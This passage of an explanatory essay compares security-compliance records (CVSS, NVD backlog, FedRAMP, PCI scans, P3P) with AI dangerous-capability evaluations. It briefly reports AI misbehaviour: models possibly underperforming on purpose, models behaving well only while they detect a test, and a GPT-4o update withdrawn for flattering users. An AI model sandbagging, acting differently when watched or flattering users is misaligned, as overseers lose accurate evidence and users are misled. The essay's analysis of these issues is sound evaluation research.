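The US government adopted a stricter version in June 2026, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to patch according to real-world risk instead of CVSS severity (Mascellino, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, 2026). The order sets deadlines using four yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the full table.

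If the mail flaw isn't on the list, an agency has three days to fix a publicly exposed server and 60 days to fix the test machine. If attackers couldn't automate the attack because it depended on conditions outside their control, the flaw would still score 8.1, but the agency could wait until the test machine's next major upgrade to fix it. The old "above 7" rule would have treated both versions of the flaw as urgent.

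Once the flaw is on the list, though, both machines get the same three-day deadline, plus an investigation into whether someone has already broken in. CISA's questions cover whether the public can reach a machine but not what the machine does. They therefore miss some of the distinction that CERT/CC's longer tree makes, but they probably make the deadlines easier to enforce, because an agency has less room to argue about whether a server is on the internet than about whether harm would be "medium" or "high".

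### "Below threshold"

AI developers compress their findings in a similar way when they report dangerous capabilities. A developer's safety framework may require stronger safeguards for a model that crosses a certain threshold, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Evaluators test the model and conclude that it is "below threshold". That result is even less detailed than a CVSS score, and it has no standard vector that would let a reader recover the details.

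Suppose the threshold is solving half of 40 tasks, and the model falls below it by solving 18, or 45%. With so few tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60%, so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could easily be above 50%. Someone who sees only the conclusion doesn't learn that two more correct answers would have reversed it.

The result also depends on elicitation, the work evaluators do to draw out a model's best performance. They may write better prompts, give the model tools, train it further or let it try repeatedly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A test that allows one attempt is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve who can make ten and recognize a success.

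Evaluators may have doubts that no score would show. They may have run out of time, suspected that the model was deliberately underperforming, or disagreed about whether the tasks resembled the real danger. An overseer would want to know this before deciding how much to rely on the result.

Losing context is in one respect worse for AI evaluations than for software flaws. CVSS assumes a knowledgeable attacker and a bad outcome, so a score without context usually makes a flaw look more urgent than it is on a particular machine, but weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model that solved 2 of the 40 tasks after months of expert effort and a model that solved 19 in an afternoon would both be "below threshold".

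## How records go out of date

An evaluation record describes a system at the time of a test, but people may rely on it for months afterwards. Three delays can make it wrong:

- The reference data lag behind the world. A scanner finds only the flaws that somebody has already described in a form it can use.
- The test lags behind the reference data. A flaw may join the list the day after a scan.
- The system changes after the test.

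Suppose an organization runs version 4.2.5 of the imaginary mail program and scans its server on the last day of each month:

| Date | Event | Latest scan result | Real condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | A CVE entry for the flaw appears, without a product name that the scanner can use. | Clean | Vulnerable |
| March 31 | The scan runs but can't connect the flaw to the program. | Clean | Vulnerable |
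| April 10 | An analyst adds the product name. | Clean | Vulnerable |
| April 30 | The scan runs and finds the flaw. | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| May 4 | An administrator installs the fixed version. | Vulnerable | Fixed |
| May 31 | The scan runs again. | Clean | Fixed |

The latest result is correct on only four of the 89 days between March 3 and May 31. Daily scans would have detected the flaw on April 10 and the repair on May 4, but the results for the 38 days before April 10 would have been no more accurate.

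### How often to repeat a test

A simple model shows how much frequent testing helps. Suppose that changes which void a result arrive at random at an average rate r, and that somebody repeats the test every T. The chance that no such change has arrived by time t after a test is e^(−rt). The average of this over the interval between tests is the share of time when the record is current. The remainder is the share when it is stale:

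```
stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)
```

The table below assumes one voiding change a month on average. The right-hand column also assumes that each result takes a week (a quarter of a month) to reach its readers.

| Frequency of tests | Stale share, immediate results | Stale share, results a week late |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 92% | 94% |
| Twice a year | 83% | 87% |
| Once a month | 37% | 51% |
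| Four times a month | 12% | 31% |

Testing twice a year instead of once doubles the cost and achieves little, because a change that invalidates the record usually comes within weeks after each test. When tests are much more frequent than such changes, the record is out of date for roughly rT/2 of the time, where r is the rate of changes and T is the interval between tests, so halving the interval halves that share. At that frequency, a week's delay in reporting can do more harm than the gap between tests.

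Testing after each change works better than testing on a schedule. Both would mean about one test a month here, but with results a week late, the record would be out of date 22% of the time with testing after each change and 51% of the time with scheduled testing. Testing after each change does require the tester to learn about every change that matters.

In the model, changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, each one voids the whole record, and no later change undoes an earlier one. In practice, updates often come on a schedule. If a company releases a new version on the first of every month and tests it the next day, the record is stale for about one day in 30. Many changes also affect only part of a record, and a stale conclusion may still be true. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing testing schedules.

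The model also assumes that each test gives the right answer on the day. When the reference data are late, it doesn't.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

Until 2024, the contractors who enrich CVE entries for NVD generally kept up with new ones. In February of that year their contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the lapse to a problem NIST had known about since at least July 2022. The contract had to go to a small business, and a larger company had bought the business that held it. CISA, which had supplied about half of the database's funding in 2023, also didn't renew its support.

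NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that analysts would have had to complete about 6,200 entries a month, but they had never completed more than 5,000. The new team wasn't fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

CVE submissions also rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but more than 48,000 new ones arrived.

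Delays affected even urgent entries. Of 226 flaws that joined CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities before NIST had analysed them, NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34%. The inspector general chose the one-weekday standard because NIST hadn't set its own. The standard is demanding, but attackers were already using these flaws, and under CISA's June 2026 order a federal agency may have only three days to fix one.

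For several months in 2025, NVD's public dashboard also showed inaccurate counts of entries received and under analysis, so users couldn't easily tell how far behind NVD was. NIST accepted all the report's recommendations, although its lawyers objected that the draft left out relevant legal duties and the surge in CVEs that came with AI.

In April 2026, NIST gave up trying to enrich everything. It made four changes:

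- Analysts now give priority to flaws that are on CISA's list, in software that the federal government uses, or in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Other entries still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment.
- NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one.
- When someone modifies an entry after enrichment, analysts look at it again only if they know that the modification materially affects their work.
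- Unenriched entries from before March 1, 2026 went into a "Not Scheduled" category, to wait until resources allow.

NIST had defended second scores as a check on biased submitters, but it gave the inspector general no evidence of bias. When the inspector general's specialists scored 69 flaws twice, the two vectors matched for only eight. Another score of this kind was probably not the best use of an analyst's time.

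The priority list is harder to judge. Starting with flaws that attackers are using makes sense, but CISA adds a flaw to its list only after someone has detected an attack. If a program is popular with small hotels and no federal agency uses it, a flaw in it may stay unenriched until criminals have exploited it. Users can email NIST to request enrichment, but they first have to know that the entry matters to them.

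NVD soon faced many more vulnerabilities under the policy. Google counted 5,045 new vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Even the January figure was more than NVD's analysts had ever processed in a month. By November 13, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, about twice its total for 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) had cited forecasts of around 50,000 and 70,135 for the whole year.

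A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new entries to people searching code with AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, which supports NIST's decision to be selective. But at that rate, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

In August, NIST asked the public how to modernize the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for AI. It posed 30 questions and described "periodic scanning, static prioritization, and manual remediation" as increasingly inadequate, according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026). NIST also asked whether the identifiers, product names and severity scores are still good enough, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). Comments closed on October 13. NIST wants vulnerability management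 to become continuous, which would shorten the wait between a new entry and the next test but wouldn't help when no tool can match an entry to a product.

### When missing data looks like a clean result

Scanners commonly check for known flaws by listing the programs on a computer and looking up each one in a database. For the mail server, the scanner searches for every flaw that affects version 4.2.5 of Acme Mail. If the relevant CVE entry describes the flaw in a sentence but has no product name in the expected format, the search doesn't return it. The scanner then reports no known flaws, and it doesn't report an error because the search ran correctly.

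SCAP's "unknown" and "notchecked" results don't solve this, because they apply only to rules in a checklist. A flaw that nobody has written a test for has no rule, so it doesn't appear in the report.

Scanners can sometimes detect a flaw even when NVD lacks data on it, because some scanner makers research flaws themselves and the organization that submits a CVE entry may list the affected products. But the inspector general found that even large organizations struggle to write those lists in NIST's format, so analysts often redo them. CISA stopped producing the lists in December 2024, partly because the work took so long, and NVD became the only federal source for them.

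The scanner could show this gap by printing the date of its reference data and the number of recent entries it couldn't match to any product. "No known flaws, but 27,000 entries unmatched" would be more accurate and much less reassuring than "no known flaws".

### What a cloud provider must update

Security plans also go out of date when the system changes. FedRAMP complained in its January 2026 proposal that cloud providers add services without describing them in their main documents, which confuses agencies considering them. Under the proposal, a provider would have to update its machine-readable package by the end of the month after it completes a significant change, so the update for a change completed on February 12 would be due by March 31.

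A provider's first failure would bring a public notice and three months to fix the problem. After a second failure within a year, the provider would lose its certification and have to wait another three months before resubmitting. FedRAMP also suggested it might publish how long each provider takes to update its documents.

In March, after the public comments, FedRAMP planned a much weaker requirement. Only Class D providers would have to update their packages to reflect significant changes, and only twice a year. Under the model above, a package with one significant change a quarter would be out of date about 57% of the time if updated twice a year, and 75% if updated once.

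The final rules, from June, depend on the type of change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three:

| Type of change | Definition | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Part of regular operations or repairs | No notice |
| Adaptive | Not routine, but without substantive new risks that need assessing in depth | Notify agencies and FedRAMP within 10 business days of finishing |
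| Transformative | Likely to affect earlier judgements about risk | Notify them 30 and 10 business days before starting and again afterwards, and update the documentation within 30 business days of finishing |

The 30 business days for the biggest changes is about six weeks, close to the January deadline. Providers must also report changes every quarter. Sorting changes by type is a sensible way to spare agencies notices about routine repairs, but the provider decides which type a change belongs to, and "adaptive" involves far less work than "transformative". An agency can challenge that decision when it receives a notice, which has to explain the choice and include the provider's analysis of the impact. If the provider calls a change routine, the agency receives no notice and has nothing to challenge.

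### The same name, a different model

All three delays can affect AI evaluations. The benchmark, which serves as the reference data, can fall behind what models can do. Evaluators take time to run it, and the system may have changed by the time anyone reads the result.

A developer can change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. A record that named only "GPT-4o" would appear to cover the model before the update, during it and after the withdrawal. Some developers offer fixed, dated versions to programmers, which lets an evaluator specify which model a test covered, but the public may be using a different version. A developer can also change the hidden instructions or filters around a model without changing the model itself.

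Existing records make it hard to detect any of this, because the test date is optional and the service that ran the model is usually missing. If a reader suspects that a model has changed, they often can't tell which version the result describes.

Even when the developer changes nothing, someone else may give the model new tools or a better scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching to a stronger scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score. A result from the weaker scaffold alone would have become a poor guide once customers started using the stronger one. New tools can also create risks that the original test could not measure. For example, a test of whether a chatbot gives bad financial advice would not measure the harm it could do if it could log in to a bank account.

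Better elicitation after release has a similar effect, and outsiders can do it too. It doesn't change the original model, so a rule that required a new test only when the developer released a new version wouldn't cover it. The developer may not know it has happened.

### Benchmarks that stop separating models

A benchmark can also age while the model and everything around it stay the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are near the highest level that it seems to allow. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the expected noise in a test of n questions:

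```
noise = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )
index = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / noise)² )
```

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on the √n in the noise formula. Akhtar and colleagues used √n instead of the standard n so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate, but this treats a test with 400 questions as if it had 20. If the top five models score between 90% and 92% on such a test, the index is 0.95 ("very high") with √n but 0.38 ("moderate") with n. When they checked this choice across their benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are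 saturated.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those released in the past two years. That difference was not statistically significant, although age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. Keeping the questions secret didn't appear to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to draw a conclusion.

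When a benchmark saturates, old scores remain accurate but become less useful for comparing models. Suppose a benchmark tests whether models refuse dangerous requests, and every leading model now scores about 99%. A new model's 99% doesn't show whether it is safer than the last one, or whether either would refuse a cleverer request. The models may have mastered the task, or the questions may have become too easy to reveal the remaining weaknesses.

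Scores can also level off because the benchmark is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. They recommend that creators decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. Evaluation Cards have a lifecycle field for benchmarks, but it is empty.

### Which changes should void a result

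If every change voided every result, developers who update their products weekly would rarely have a valid record, and people would soon ignore the rule. FedRAMP's categories of changes are a starting point, but its "routine" category fits AI badly. A developer may retrain a model every month as part of normal operations, and any of those updates could change how the model responds to a dangerous request.

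It makes more sense to ask which conclusions a change could overturn:

| Change | Conclusions in doubt | Conclusions that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model. | All of them | None, until someone tests it again |
| The company alters its hidden instructions or filters. | How often the product refuses harmful requests | What the model can do without them |
| Someone builds a better scaffold or finds better prompts. | That the model can't do something | That it can |
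| The benchmark becomes saturated. | Which leading model is better | The scores themselves |

The row on scaffolds and prompts matters most for safety. Better methods can overturn a finding that a model can't help with a biological weapon, but not a finding that it can. Reassuring results therefore go out of date faster than alarming ones, and an overseer has more reason to insist on repeating the tests behind them.

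The margin between a model's score and the threshold matters as well. In the earlier example, the threshold was 20 out of 40 tasks. If a new scaffold let models solve six more, a model that had solved 18 would now be over the threshold, while one that had solved 2 would still be well below it. An overseer could therefore demand a prompt retest of the first model and let the second wait, but only if the record includes the scores.

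Someone also has to notice the change. Developers can report their own updates, and a record could list in advance the changes that would make it expire. An outsider could ask a model the same questions every day and look for shifts in its answers, which would catch some unannounced updates. But if a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, its score can easily vary by three or four percentage points by chance, so the daily test would miss small changes. It would almost certainly miss an increase in how often the model gives dangerous instructions from once to twice in 1,000 attempts. Testing the model on its own also wouldn't detect a better scaffold that someone else had built for it.

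## How a passing record can hide what was never tested

A record can mislead even when it is new, because a good result covers only what was tested. Suppose a security checklist has 200 rules. A scanner can check 120 of them, but a person has to check the other 80, which cover things like staff training and recovery plans. The scanner reports 114 passes and 6 failures, and nobody checks the other 80.

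```
passes as a share of checked rules = 114 / 120 = 95%
passes as a share of all rules     = 114 / 200 = 57%
```

Both figures are correct, but only 57% of the requirements have been shown to be met. The true share could be anywhere from 57%, if the system fails all 80 unchecked requirements, to 97%, if it meets them all. It would be unwise to assume that 95% of the unchecked requirements would pass too, because software mostly checks simple settings, which are among the easiest things to fix.

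### What the score counts

XCCDF, the checklist format in SCAP, would give this system 95% if all the rules had equal weight and belonged to one group. NIST defines four scoring models for the format, and all four treat the nine possible results in the same way:

| Result | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| pass, fixed | Counts as a pass |
| fail, error, unknown | Counts as a rule that did not pass |
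| notchecked, notapplicable, notselected, informational | Left out of the calculation |

Counting errors as failures is cautious, but the score leaves out rules the scanner never tried to check. It scored 95% without trying the other 80 rules. If it had tried them and hit an error each time, it would have scored 57%.

The default model, which every tool must support, can inflate a system's score even more. It scores each group of rules out of 100, then averages the groups by weight. Suppose the 200 rules form two groups of equal weight. One has 119 rules, all checked, of which 113 pass, so it scores 95. The other has 81 rules, of which the scanner checks only one. That rule passes, so the group scores 100. Because this one rule counts as much as the 119 in the first group combined, the overall score rises to 97.5.

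Another model gives a 1 if every counted rule passes and a 0 otherwise. Once an administrator fixes the six failures, the system scores 1 even though 80 rules are still unchecked.

The data file includes the 80 "notchecked" entries, but NIST describes the human-readable report as a score and a list of the rules that passed and failed. A manager who reads only that report may never learn about the unchecked rules.

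Unchecked rules are the easiest gap to notice, because the checklist names them. Other gaps leave less trace:

| Gap | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| A computer is missing from the inventory. | Nothing |
| No tool can test a requirement. | "Not checked", if the format has that value |
| A tool looks for a flaw and misses it. | A false "pass" |
| No requirement covers the harm. | Nothing |

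### Missing and duplicate devices

Since 2012, the US government has been trying to give its civilian agencies automatic inventories through a programme called Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM). Software finds the devices on an agency's network, checks them for insecure settings and known flaws, and sends the results to the agency's dashboard. The agencies' data also feeds a federal dashboard at CISA, which runs the programme. GAO has estimated the cost through 2031 at around $10 billion.

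In 2020 GAO examined how three agencies used CDM to track their devices and software. The tools had found devices the agencies hadn't known about. But in one part of one agency's operations, the tools had assigned at least two identifiers to about 40% of devices, so a single laptop could appear as two. The Indian Health Service hadn't linked any devices in its CDM data to the systems they supported. These errors also affected the risk scores the programme calculates to compare agencies. All three agencies had working dashboards, but none used them to make security decisions, largely because the data were poor.

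Duplicate entries can hide missing devices. If an agency has 1,000 devices, but its tools find only 700 and list 250 of those twice, its inventory will have 950 entries. The White House budget office expects agencies to report at least 90% of their government-furnished equipment through CDM. This agency would seem to have reached 95%, although it had never scanned 300 of its devices.

The DHS inspector general's *DHS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation Program* (2021) found that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had spent more than $180 million on its internal version of the program between 2013 and 2020. The department's first dashboard crashed soon after launch, and staff could neither find the cause nor recover it. In March 2020, the replacement contained less than half of the required data on hardware and software.

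The Commerce Department's inspector general compared the devices in the department's CDM data with its official list of 303 systems. Only 69 of the systems (23%) had any devices linked to them, according to *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management Hinder the Department's Enterprise Cybersecurity* (2024). The share was lower among the most important systems, with devices linked to 5 of the 32 where a breach could be severe or catastrophic and 4 of the 40 that the department considered especially valuable.

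The scanners may still have checked many of these systems' devices, but nobody could tell from the data which system a device belonged to. If a scanner finds a serious flaw on an unlinked server, the person looking at the dashboard can't tell whether the server supports a staff newsletter or a weather satellite.

The problems have lasted, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), which reports that 16 of 23 agencies had trouble with their hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices, and 20 had trouble with data quality or with combining data from different sources. Officials at three agencies had to correct their data by hand every time they used it for an annual security report. Yet 22 of the 23 agencies said that CDM had helped reduce their exposure to attack. Both findings can be true because an administrator can fix a flaw on a laptop without knowing how many laptops the agency owns.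 An overseer, however, needs that total to know how much of the agency has been checked.

### A shop with known flaws

Finding out what a scanner misses requires testing it on a target with known flaws. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built such a target for *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. Businesses that take payment cards must meet a security standard called PCI DSS, which the major card brands maintain through a council. Most online shops show that they comply by sending their bank quarterly results from an outside scan and a quarterly questionnaire that they fill in themselves. Only businesses with more than about a million card transactions a year may also need an on-site audit.

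The researchers built BuggyCart by taking real online-shop software and adding 35 flaws that they could switch on and off. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, and the scheme's rules would require a shop to fix 26 of those before it could be certified. The six it could not detect involved stored data, such as unencrypted passwords, which nobody can inspect from outside.

With every flaw switched on, the researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of which the council had approved. They fixed only what each company required and then had the shop scanned again. All six companies certified it:

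| Scanner | Price per year | Approved | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 had identical results because Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's equipment, though it charged a sixth of the price. Even the best scanner certified a shop with seven flaws that the rules required the shop to fix, including letting customers log in over an unencrypted connection.

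Scanners 1 and 4 detected seven of the remaining flaws, including a database that anyone on the internet could try to reach, but let the shop leave them unfixed. The scheme's guidelines treat such a database as an automatic failure. According to the study's main text, five of the six companies broke the guidelines in this way, although the abstract gives the number as six.

The scanners did worst on flaws in the shop's own code. BuggyCart's two login pages were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the site runs them. Both flaws had a CVSS score of 9.8, and none of the six scanners found either. The scanners had apparently tested for such flaws, since each scan sent between 23,912 and 147,038 requests to the site. Scanner 2 reported an SQL injection flaw, but it was a false alarm, and the researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate.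 They also tried four general-purpose website scanners, but only one found either flaw, and it missed the other.

In May 2019 Rahaman and colleagues checked 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They ran only 17 of the 29 tests to avoid disrupting the sites. Even so, 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification.

One flaw accounts for much of that figure. On 63% of the sites, pages loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering, and only one of the six scanners had detected this in BuggyCart. Without this flaw, the figure would have been at most 66%, and at least 43% because 43% of the sites had two or more serious flaws. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they couldn't confirm it.

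A scan covers only a small part of the standard. The longest questionnaire for merchants had 340 questions, and the researchers judged that a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of them. For the other 309, the bank has to trust the merchant unless an auditor visits. The retailer Target had been marked as compliant when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013 through weaknesses inside its network.

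The council told the researchers that it had passed their paper to the companies that run the test sites it uses to approve scanners. It also released version 4.0 of the standard in 2022, and the last of the new requirements took effect on March 31, 2025. Shops now have to list and justify the scripts on their payment pages and make sure that nobody has altered them, which addresses the most common serious flaw in the study. But in January 2025, the council removed the detailed script requirements from the questionnaire for shops that outsource all card handling. These shops instead confirm that their sites aren't susceptible to script attacks. Finding out whether scanners have become better at detecting SQL injection would take another test like BuggyCart.

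Better scanners wouldn't help with harms outside the standard, which exists to protect card data. An online pharmacy could meet every requirement, lose its customers' medical details and still have a correct certificate.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

AI evaluators face all these gaps, and their list of requirements is much less settled. They also have to ask whether a test measures what its name suggests, which is called construct validity. A bathroom scale, for example, has poor construct validity as a test of fitness, however precise it is.

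In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in what the benchmarks were meant to measure, the tasks they used and how they scored answers. All of these weaknesses undermined the conclusions people drew from the benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models.

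Consider an imaginary benchmark called "harmlessness", which consists of 500 dangerous requests. A model refuses 495 of them and scores 99%. There are several reasons to doubt that the model is 99% harmless, or that the phrase means anything:

- A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100%.
- All the requests are blunt. An attacker might split one into a series of innocent-looking questions.
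- The model only has to write answers. It may behave differently when it can send emails or run programs.

The record of this test could fully meet the standards of Every Eval Ever, including the harness, the temperature and all 500 answers. Someone else could rerun the test and get 99% again. Repeating a test checks whether the score is reliable, but not whether the benchmark measures what it is named for.

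Evaluators can gather some evidence on whether a benchmark measures harmlessness. If it does, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of harmful behaviour and cause fewer problems in use. If rewording the questions changes the ranking of the models, the benchmark is partly measuring how they respond to the wording.

### Risks without an accepted test

For some risks, there is no agreed test to run. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. None of them has a generally accepted test with an agreed pass mark, and for each of them evaluators have to rely on something easier to measure:

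| Risk | What evaluators can measure | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether a model can break into practice systems | Whether it could beat defenders who notice and respond |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether it can answer expert questions or help with safe substitute tasks | Whether it would enable a novice to make a weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether volunteers change their minds after a short conversation | What months of daily use would do |
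| Loss of human control | How it behaves in staged scenarios | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |

Cyberattacks are probably the easiest of these risks to test, because a break-in either works or doesn't, and a practice system can closely resemble a real one. Loss of control may be the hardest, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends. A "pass" on loss of control could therefore provide much less reassurance than a "pass" on cyberattacks.

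The code also sensibly asks developers to look for other risks, but a form cannot include a field for a harm nobody has thought of.

### What "no dangerous capability found" depends on

Even a good test can establish only that the evaluators didn't find something. Imagine that they let a model attempt a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be about 3%, the highest rate that a standard 95% confidence limit allows:

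```
(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03
```

At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. However many attempts evaluators make, a run of failures can't rule out, at this level of confidence, that an attacker who tries equally often will probably succeed. Evaluators therefore need to make many more attempts than they expect an attacker to make, which is difficult when each attempt takes an agent several hours.

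This calculation assumes that the attacker uses the same methods as the evaluators. A score of zero can have several causes, and some of them would disappear if someone tried harder:

- **Refusal.** The model may be able to do the task but decline. Someone who can train the model further may be able to remove its refusals.
- **One missing step.** A model that can do four steps of a five-step task will never complete it alone. It could still be very useful to a person who can do the fifth.
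- **A broken test.** HELM's mistaken zero for Pythia-6.9B was on a test of reasoning, where it looks like a bad result that somebody should investigate. On a test of dangerous capabilities, it would look like good news.

BuggyCart suggests a way to judge how far to trust a "nothing found" result. The researchers knew what the scanners had missed because they had planted the flaws themselves. AI evaluators can similarly train a copy of a model to hide a harmless skill, then ask a separate team to draw it out. If the team fails, its failure to find a dangerous capability in the real model is weak evidence that there isn't one. Success would make a "nothing found" result more credible, although a planted skill may be easier to draw out than one the model acquired in ordinary training.

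### Making the gaps countable

Defenders of structured records can fairly reply that the format makes some of these gaps easier to find. Anyone can count the 80 unchecked rules in the XCCDF file because each one has its own entry. If the assessor had instead written a 60-page report about the tests that were done, a reader would have to know all 200 rules to work out which were missing. The inspector general at Commerce could identify 234 systems without linked devices because both lists were available as data. Reuel and colleagues could calculate that 96.5% of the AI results they studied lacked a basic setting only because the shared format has a place for those settings.

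The reply works only if people can record "not tested" as a value. A blank field doesn't show whether nobody ran the test or nobody reported the result. Entering a zero, as one of Every Eval Ever's converters does, is worse, because zero is the best possible score on a test of dangerous capabilities. The payment-card scheme handles this better in its full audits. Under version 4.0, an assessor who marks a requirement "not tested" must declare the whole assessment partial.

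The records also need a list of what should have been tested. In XCCDF this is the checklist, and in OSCAL it is the assessment plan. Every Eval Ever has no equivalent, because it records results one run at a time. If a developer planned ten safety tests, ran three and filed those, the repository would contain three complete records and no sign of the other seven. A developer could solve this by publishing the list of planned tests first, then filing either a result or "not tested" for each one.

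A list can't include devices or harms its author doesn't know about, so an overseer has to look for them elsewhere. Purchase records and network traffic can reveal computers missing from the list, and incident reports can reveal harms that no benchmark covers. An overseer who reads the 200-rule file can ask for the 57% to appear next to the 95%, but neither figure includes a server the organization has forgotten.

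## How records are gamed and how they can be checked

Somebody may leave a server out of a record by accident or because they know it would fail a check. Suppose a company has 200 servers and 40 old ones fail, giving it an 80% pass rate. If it reclassifies those 40 as a separate "legacy system" and leaves that system out of the assessment, its pass rate rises to 100% although nothing has become safer. An AI developer can narrow an assessment in a similar way by testing a model only in English or without the tools that customers will give it.

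Structured files make it fairly easy to catch a company narrowing the scope of its assessment. An overseer can compare this year's list of servers with last year's and, if 40 are missing, ask what happened to them. The overseer can also decide what the assessment must include instead of leaving that to the company.

### Choosing a lenient assessor

A company that can't change the scope of an assessment may be able to switch to a more lenient assessor. Online shops that take payment cards pay for the security scans they have to pass, and they choose the scanning company from an approved list. *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007) reported complaints about this from people in the trade. Jeremiah Grossman's firm, WhiteHat Security, was one of 135 approved scanners. He said some customers had disputed the severity of flaws because they needed to pass, and that his firm had sent them to a competitor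 it expected to be more lenient. He knew of no penalty for scanners that found too little. Rich Mogull, a security consultant, said companies openly threatened to take their business elsewhere if a scanner was too tough.

The council that maintains the card standard replied that scanners had to pass an "arduous" test of their tools. That test can show that a scanner can find flaws, but not that it will report them when a customer doesn't want it to. The council also said that no compliant company had suffered a breach. CardSystems, a payment processor, passed an independent audit in 2003 and received Visa's approval in 2004, before thieves exposed the data of 40 million cardholders. A council spokesperson argued that the company wasn't compliant because it had stored data that the standard prohibits, but by that reasoning no breach could ever count against a certificate or the assessor behind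 it.

These are anecdotes from 2007, but the later BuggyCart experiment also found that approved scanners differed widely in what they let through. A shop can exploit such differences by trying several. If five scanners each have a 30% chance of passing an insecure shop, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes it is 83%:

```
1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83
```

A shop that hired several assessors could send its bank only the passing result. An overseer could prevent this by assigning the assessor, or by requiring companies to name every assessor they hired in the past year, including any they dismissed. Publishing each assessor's pass rate is less useful, because a high rate may only mean that the assessor has careful clients. An overseer can measure leniency directly by sending assessors a system with planted flaws, as long as they don't realize it's a test.

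### Declaring what isn't true

If nobody checks a record, a company can file a false one. This happened on a large scale with P3P, a format for describing a website's privacy practices to software. The World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, published it in 2002. Its short form is a string of three- and four-letter codes about cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognize visitors.

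Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to decide which cookies to accept. By default, it blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came without codes or if the codes described collecting personal data without giving users a choice. Websites therefore had a good reason to send codes, but the browser hardly checked them. It looked for combinations to block, ignored invalid codes and didn't check whether required ones were missing.

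*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) collected the P3P strings from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them (34%). About 98% of the strings with errors passed the browser's default filter, compared with 99.5% of those without detectable errors. Amazon's entire string was "AMZN", which means nothing in P3P, and Facebook's had been "HONK" a year earlier.

Many of the errors were probably accidental. Some administrators had swapped two letters in a code, and six domains that hosted many sites accounted for 40% of the faulty strings. But 2,756 sites used the same string, "CAO PSA OUR", which left out required information. Microsoft's support website had suggested this string as a way around a cookie problem.

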